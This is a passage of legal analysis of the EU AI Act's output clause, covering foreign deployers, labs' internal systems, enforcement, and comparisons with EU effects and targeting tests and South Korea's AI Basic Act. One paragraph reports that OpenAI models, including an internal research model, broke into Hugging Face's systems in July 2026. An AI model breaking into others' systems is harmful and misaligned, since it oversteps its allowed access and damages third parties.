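The designer of the Moroccan client's logo is in a very different position, even on the literal reading, under which the Act applies to the designer. An image generator used to make logos is not a high-risk system, and none of the bans is relevant. The labelling duty for images does not cover an ordinary logo, because it applies to deep fakes, which are pictures that resemble real people, objects, places or events and could pass for authentic.

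The remaining duty concerns AI literacy. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but since the 2026 amendment it has required them to take measures that support it. Article 99 sets no maximum fine for breaching this duty, so any penalty depends on national law. The designer might need to hold a short training session. It would have more duties if the client had asked for a realistic fake photograph of a footballer wearing the brand, because that would be a deep fake.

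The developer of the image generator must mark its outputs in a machine-readable way. If it sells the generator in the Union, it already has this duty under point (a), regardless of the logo. The output clause matters only if the developer does not sell it there, and the Commission's limit for unforeseeable use would then often protect the developer. The clause could cover any designer in the world, as critics complain, but the burden on most designers would be slight.

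### General-purpose models and unreleased systems

Point (c) covers AI systems but not general-purpose AI models, as Bartylla also notes. During the negotiations, lawmakers added such models to point (a) but not to point (c). The Act's structure suggests why. A model is a component that needs an interface and other parts before anyone can use it, so the output that reaches the Union comes from a system. The duties for models also begin when the provider places the model on the Union market. If the clause covered models, a developer that kept its model out of the Union might still have to publish a summary of its training data because someone in the Union read text the model produced.

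A model can still come under the Act through a system. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market. But a system is not made available or put into service merely because its output reaches the Union.

This distinction matters for AI developers that use their strongest systems internally before release, or never release them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* applies the output clause to research results that a developer's system produces abroad and its staff use in the Union, on the ground that the Act's definitions do not distinguish between internal and external systems. The argument does not depend on the wider meaning of "provider", because a developer that runs its own system is a deployer. If staff in the Union can log in to the system themselves, the developer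 has arguably put it into service for its own use in the Union, so point (a) would apply and the output clause would be unnecessary.

The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. A laboratory could argue that it runs its current system only to develop the next one, so the exclusion covers that use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* replies that the exclusion covers work on a system before its deployment, not the use of a deployed system to produce research. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps AI systems used for research and development under the Act unless they were built solely for scientific research.

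The reply treats the current system as deployed because the laboratory uses it internally, but the output clause is needed only if the system has stayed abroad. On the literal definition, a system that has stayed abroad has not been put into service, so the laboratory can keep testing and improving it under the exclusion indefinitely. The exclusion would still not cover everyday use, such as having the system write code for colleagues in Paris. A laboratory that improves its system by observing that use would be hard to classify.

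The separate exemption for scientific research, in Article 2(6), helps less, because the laboratory must have developed the system specifically and solely for that research. The paper borrows EU chemicals law's distinction between small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions and research aimed at products. On this basis, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour, but not a system that improves the laboratory's training methods or its use of chips. The paper concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since CERN's Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on an enormous scale.

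Even if the argument succeeds, the laboratory would have few duties under the clause alone. An assistant for AI research is not in any high-risk category. The laboratory would have to support its staff's AI literacy and perhaps mark some generated content. The duties that address the dangers of very capable AI, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, are in the chapter on general-purpose models, to which point (c) does not apply. The paper's more useful argument for those duties, based on Recital 97, is that the laboratory builds the model into a system and puts that system into service for its staff in the Union. But the recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

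Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that what stays in-house is outside the Act. She wrote after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Because Andrš is concerned with models, the output clause alone cannot settle whether the Act applies. The break-in would also be hard to fit into point (c), because Hugging Face was harmed by the model's output rather than using it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

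### Enforcement against a firm with no Union presence

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching most duties of providers and deployers, including the transparency duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. In each case the higher figure applies, or the lower one for smaller companies. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. That power is separate and does not extend to companies that the Act covers only through the output clause.

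The responsible authority depends on the system. The amendment gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive power over most systems that a company builds on its own or its group's general-purpose model, including when the same group uses them. The AI Office would therefore normally be responsible for a laboratory's internal system, and the Dutch authorities for the shipping company in Singapore.

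These authorities can demand documents, inspect premises, order corrections and take a system off the market. A firm that sends only outputs has no product on the Union market to remove, so it does not face that last measure, which is a serious threat to a foreign manufacturer. An authority can also fine the firm, but the fine is difficult to collect if the firm has no assets in the Union, because courts elsewhere generally do not enforce another state's regulatory penalties without a treaty. Denmark's doubts in 2021 about enforcing the clause still have no clear answer.

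An authorised representative would help, at least with high-risk systems. This is a person or company in the Union that keeps the provider's documents for ten years, cooperates with the authorities and, as Yusifli notes, can end its mandate if the provider breaks the rules. But Article 22 requires a foreign provider to appoint one only before making a high-risk system available on the Union market, and it does not apply to deployers. So the companies that are hardest to reach do not have to appoint a representative. The GDPR, by contrast, requires most foreign businesses it covers to appoint one even if they have sold no product in the Union.

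Pressure is more likely to come from clients in the Union. Okoro and Radeljić distinguish legal exposure under the Act from contractual exposure, in which a European customer demands audits, warranties or notice of incidents from its supplier. For example, a lender in the Union that relies on credit scores from a company in Lagos can refuse to buy them unless the company provides evidence of testing and human oversight. Okoro and Radeljić stress that such a contract does not put the supplier under the Act, but the lender can enforce it like any other contract. This pressure depends on there being a client, so it would not affect a foreign dating app that deals directly with its users.

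It is unclear whether any authority has yet relied on the output clause. The AI Office first used its new powers over model providers in late August 2026, according to a blog post by the software vendor Unless, *Model access is a supply chain* (2026). The Office asked developers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. Those requests concerned general-purpose models, so they did not depend on the output clause. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, a case under the clause would most likely concern a banned practice or unlabelled AI-generated content.

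## How far does the clause go beyond the effects and targeting tests?

Long before the AI Act, the Union applied its law to foreign businesses mainly under two rules, neither of which the output clause follows. Competition law uses the effects test, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad because of its consequences at home. Consumer and data protection law use the targeting test, which covers a foreign business only if it directs its activity at people in the territory.

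### The effects test

A leading case on the effects test arose from a platinum merger. Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, a British one, planned to combine their South African platinum businesses, which would have reduced the number of South African suppliers from three to two. South Africa's competition authority did not object, but the European Commission blocked the merger in 1996. Gencor argued that the Union's merger rules could not apply to mining and refining in South Africa, but what is now the General Court ruled against it, according to the press release *The concentration between Gencor and Lonrho is incompatible with the common market* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 1999).

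In the full judgment (T-102/96, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria), the judges first asked whether the merger regulation covered the deal. They found that it did, because each company had sales of more than ECU 250 million in the Community (the ecu was the euro's predecessor). They then asked separately whether international law allowed the regulation to be applied to it, and held that it does when a merger will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community.

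They found the effect immediate because the merger itself would change the structure of the market and make abuse economically rational, even though the two remaining suppliers would dominate the market only once Russian stocks ran out. The effect was substantial, even if other regions might feel it more, because western Europe accounted for about 20% of world demand and the merger would also affect the other large supplier's sales. Harm to competition in Europe was foreseeable because the market was worldwide.

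The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) applied the same test to Intel (C-413/14 P). The Commission had fined the American chipmaker €1.06 billion for rebates and payments meant to exclude its rival AMD. Some of the agreements were with Lenovo, a Chinese company, and covered processors for delivery in China. Intel argued that these agreements covered too few products to have a substantial effect in Europe. The Court replied that probable effects are enough and that it must look at a company's conduct as a whole. The Lenovo agreements were part of a strategy to keep Lenovo notebooks with AMD processors off the market everywhere, including in Europe. According to the legal blog Competition Bulletin (2017), this was the first time the Court of Justice itself had recognised the effects test.

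The Court accepted the effects test alongside an older rule, the implementation test, which applies when foreign companies carry out their agreement in the Union. Selling there is enough to meet this test. The Court explained that both tests stop companies from evading competition law by acting abroad. The output clause has a similar purpose, but it does not include the conditions that the Court attached to effects.

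### The targeting test

The GDPR applies the targeting test to businesses that have no establishment in the Union. Under Article 3(2)(a), it covers their processing of personal data if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union, whether or not those people pay. Under Recital 23, the test is whether it is "apparent" that the business "envisages" offering services there. The fact that people in the Union can open its website is not enough to show this.

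Much of this test comes from two disputes that the Court of Justice decided together in 2010 (judgment on BAILII). Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, booked a voyage by freighter with a German company. Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, reserved rooms at the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria. EU law let consumers rely on their home courts if the trader "directed" its activity to their country, and an Austrian court asked whether a website was enough to meet that condition.

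The Court acknowledged that the wording did not make clear whether the trader had to intend this. It decided that, before making the contract, the trader must have shown an intention to do business with consumers in that country. Naming the country in an offer is clear evidence of that intention, as is paying a search engine to reach customers there. Weaker signs include foreign currencies and telephone numbers with an international code. The trader need not plan business on any particular scale. The Court took into account that Parliament had rejected a draft requiring traders to direct their activity "in a substantial way".

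This helps the case for reading intent into the output clause, because the Court resolved an unclear text in favour of intention. But "directs" suggests a purpose in a way that "is used" does not. The Court also relied on what lawmakers had rejected, and opponents of an intent requirement can do the same, because Parliament's word "intended" was left out of the final clause.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, uses the judgment to interpret the GDPR. Under its guidelines, the GDPR does not cover services that reach people in the Union only incidentally. For example, an Australian news service that accepts only users in Australia does not come under the GDPR when a subscriber keeps reading it on holiday in Germany. If the service used AI to recommend stories, however, those recommendations would be used in Germany, and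 the output clause, read literally, would apply.

The GDPR's other ground, monitoring people's behaviour, requires the behaviour to take place in the Union, but neither the article nor its recital expressly requires an intention to target anyone there. The EDPB still thinks "monitoring" implies a purpose, such as profiling, so not every online collection of data counts. One of its examples is an American consultancy that tracks shoppers by Wi-Fi in a French shopping centre and advises the centre on its layout. The GDPR applies because the shoppers are in France. If the consultancy used AI for that advice, the output clause would cover it too, because the centre uses the advice in France.

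### Four cases under the three rules

The effects test requires a consequence in the Union that is foreseeable and reaches a minimum size. The targeting test sets no minimum size, but it requires that the foreign business approach people in the Union and visibly aim to do so. The output clause requires only that someone use an output in the Union. It sets no minimum size, and its text does not require that the use be foreseeable or that the business visibly aim for it.

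The table applies the rules to cases discussed earlier. Applying the effects test to them involves some guesswork, because the courts developed it for harm to competition. Being wrongly rejected for a job, for example, is serious for the applicant but has no measurable effect on the labour market.

| Case | Effects test | Targeting test | Output clause, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign firm ranks 4,000 applicants for an employer in Lisbon | Foreseeable and immediate; substantial only if one contract is enough | Met for the employer, but not for the applicants | Applies |
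| A UK designer's logo for a Moroccan client later appears in France | Not met | Not met | Applies |
| A Singapore company ranks applicants for one job and sends the list to a recruiter in Rotterdam | Foreseeable and immediate, but hardly substantial | Doubtful, because a job is not a good or service | Applies |
| AI controls the cooling of a server farm abroad on which Spanish hospitals depend | Arguable | Met if the operator markets its hosting in Spain | Does not apply |

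The clause can protect people whom the GDPR leaves out, as in the example of the Singapore company. The EDPB does not regard staff administration as offering a service, so a Monaco company can process the salaries of its French and Italian staff without coming under Article 3(2). The same is true of a Zurich university that selects master's students from uploaded CVs, unless it specifically seeks students in the Union. The Singapore company's recruiting for Rotterdam is aimed at people there, but it offers them work rather than a service. Ranking their CVs is probably not monitoring either, although following their activity on social media might be.

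This is another difficulty for Bartylla's proposal to borrow the territorial scope of other EU laws. If the scope here came from the GDPR rather than anti-discrimination law, the ranking would not be "used in the Union" even though a recruiter in Rotterdam was reading it.

In the server farm case, the output clause is the narrowest of the three rules. It does not cover the system, because the output is used at the farm, even if a failure destroys patient records in Spain. Under the effects test, the Spanish authorities could at least argue that the harm was foreseeable, immediate and substantial, though they would have to address the difference between a probable effect and a remote risk. The targeting test might also apply if the operator openly sought Spanish customers.

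Gencor also suggests a way to challenge the clause at its outer limits. The judges asked separately whether the regulation covered the merger and whether international law allowed that. The logo designer could therefore accept that the clause covers the logo and still argue that France has too weak a connection to the designer's work. EU courts try to interpret legislation consistently with international law. The outsourcing firm would find it harder to argue that its connection to the Union is too weak, because delivering a ranking to a client in Lisbon closely resembles a sale in the Union, which satisfies the implementation test.

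A foreign firm would gain less by arguing that its own country allows what the Act restricts. In Gencor, the court found no conflict with South Africa's decision, because the South African authorities had allowed the merger without requiring it. A British designer can likewise comply with the Act without breaking British law.

### South Korea's alternative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has an effects-based rule. It applies to activities at home and abroad that affect the domestic market or users in South Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) paraphrases Article 4(1) this way, and *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the rule similarly. Neither account mentions foreseeability or a minimum size of effect, so the rule appears broader than the effects test in EU competition law.

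If the server farm served hospitals in Seoul, the Korean rule could cover its operator, because it would not matter where the cooling happens. The logo would be a weaker case under the Korean rule than under the output clause, because someone would have to show that one shop's logo affected the Korean market or users.

The two laws may overlap on recruitment. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated into English by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists assessments for employment among the uses that can make a system "high-impact". In *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, the employment law firm Littler warns multinational employers that the Act may cover centralised tools hosted abroad if they affect employees or applicants in Korea.

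But Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, explains that the Korean law mainly protects users of AI, including businesses that deploy it, whereas the EU Act protects affected persons in general. In the Korean law, only the rules on impact assessment protect affected persons as such. If an employer's software rejects a job applicant in Busan, the applicant is affected by the system without using it, and so may gain little from the law's broad reach.

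The penalties are also much lower than the EU Act's. Park puts the maximum administrative fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000. South Korea does consider size when deciding which foreign operators need a local representative. According to the US government's International Trade Administration, an operator may need one if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in the country. The Union could have used similar thresholds to spare small foreign businesses some of the cost of a broad rule.

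### The objections to its breadth

Hickman and Harper call the application of the output clause "at best uncertain, and at worst aggressively expansive". By contrast, they consider the GDPR reasonably well focused, because it applies to a foreign business only if that business does something aimed at least partly at the Union. This difference is why they complain that a business cannot control whether it comes under the Act.

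They also recognise that an intent requirement would create its own problems, since courts would have to decide what level of intent is necessary and how to prove it. The Court partly addressed this in Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof by inferring intention from things anyone could observe. For the logo designer, the evidence might be the client's brief, the languages on the artwork and the territories in the licence. Inferring intention would be less reliable for a provider whose customers generate millions of images, but a court could still look at where the provider advertises and which currencies it accepts.

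Bartylla, who is concerned mainly for providers, compares the clause to a "long-arm statute", the American term for a law that lets a state's courts hear cases against defendants from outside the state. He expects the clause to create regulatory risks worldwide until providers have reliable guidance.

Nagrath (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act as a whole burdens American companies disproportionately because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. She also objects to fines based on worldwide turnover. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was on course for $13 billion a year, so a fine could far exceed what the company earns from the regulated activity.

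Little of this is an argument against the output clause. The companies Nagrath describes supply models and systems to customers in the Union, so point (a) of Article 2(1) would cover them even if lawmakers deleted point (c). Her point about turnover is stronger for a diversified company that sells no AI in the Union and comes under the Act only because someone there uses an output. The maximum fine would still depend on the company's worldwide sales, although authorities must keep the actual fine proportionate.

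### What the breadth achieves

The strongest reason for the clause is that it covers services provided remotely from outside the Union. Without it, a recruitment agency in Lisbon that ranks applicants with high-risk AI would have to pay to meet a deployer's duties, while a competitor abroad could sell the same ranking to the same employer without that cost. Clients would then have a reason to send the work out of the Union. The Court of Justice used similar reasoning in competition law, where companies could easily have evaded the rules if their application had depended on where an agreement was made.

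This argument does not require a rule as broad as the literal clause. The foreign competitor has a client in Lisbon, so a targeting test that counted business clients would cover it too. Such a test also would not put Union firms at a disadvantage in the logo case, because the British designer was competing for work in Morocco.

Some of the extra breadth is easier to defend. If the clause required a substantial effect, it might exclude the Rotterdam applicants because there are so few of them, although the Act is supposed to protect individuals. Like the clause, the targeting test has no minimum size. A test based only on the foreign firm's immediate client would also be easy to avoid by using a sister company outside the Union. Courts could consider the arrangement as a whole, as they did in Intel, but a rule based on actual use would make this unnecessary.

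It is harder to justify applying the clause to a business that could not have known about the use and so could not have complied in time. A foreseeability requirement would keep the outsourcing firm and the Singapore company within the Act and leave out the designer who never learns of the use in France. It would also be less demanding than the targeting test, because a business can foresee a use without seeking it.

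### The proportionality limit

Bartylla derives a limit from the EU Charter for providers that have done everything reasonable to prevent use in the Union. This limit is presumably based on the freedom to conduct a business. The Court of Justice allows lawmakers to restrict that freedom quite broadly, so a provider could not count on winning with this argument.

The proposal nevertheless deals with the objection about control better than an intent requirement does. A provider that bars European customers, forbids use in the Union and acts on violations would have a defence if somebody ignored the ban. The same reasoning should protect a deployer such as the logo designer if the client breaks a promise not to use the logo in France. Bartylla confines his limit to providers, but the designer has no more control over the client than a provider has over its users.

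Bartylla's limit overlaps with the Commission's foreseeability limit for the transparency duties, which already excludes unauthorised use, but the two can lead to different results. A small provider in Peru that has never thought about Europe may have taken no precautions. The Commission's approach would protect it if use in the Union was unforeseeable, while Bartylla's would protect it only if a court decided that doing nothing was reasonable. A large provider may know that some users will get around its restrictions. It has a good case under Bartylla's approach, but under the Commission's it would have to rely on the use being unauthorised.

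Much would depend on which precautions courts accept as reasonable. The system warnings that Bartylla suggests are very easy to add, and every provider would add them if they were enough. In Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof, the Court considered a trader's activity overall, and this approach would help to expose empty precautions. A provider that forbids use in the Union in its terms of service, but advertises in German and charges in euros, should not be able to rely on the ban.
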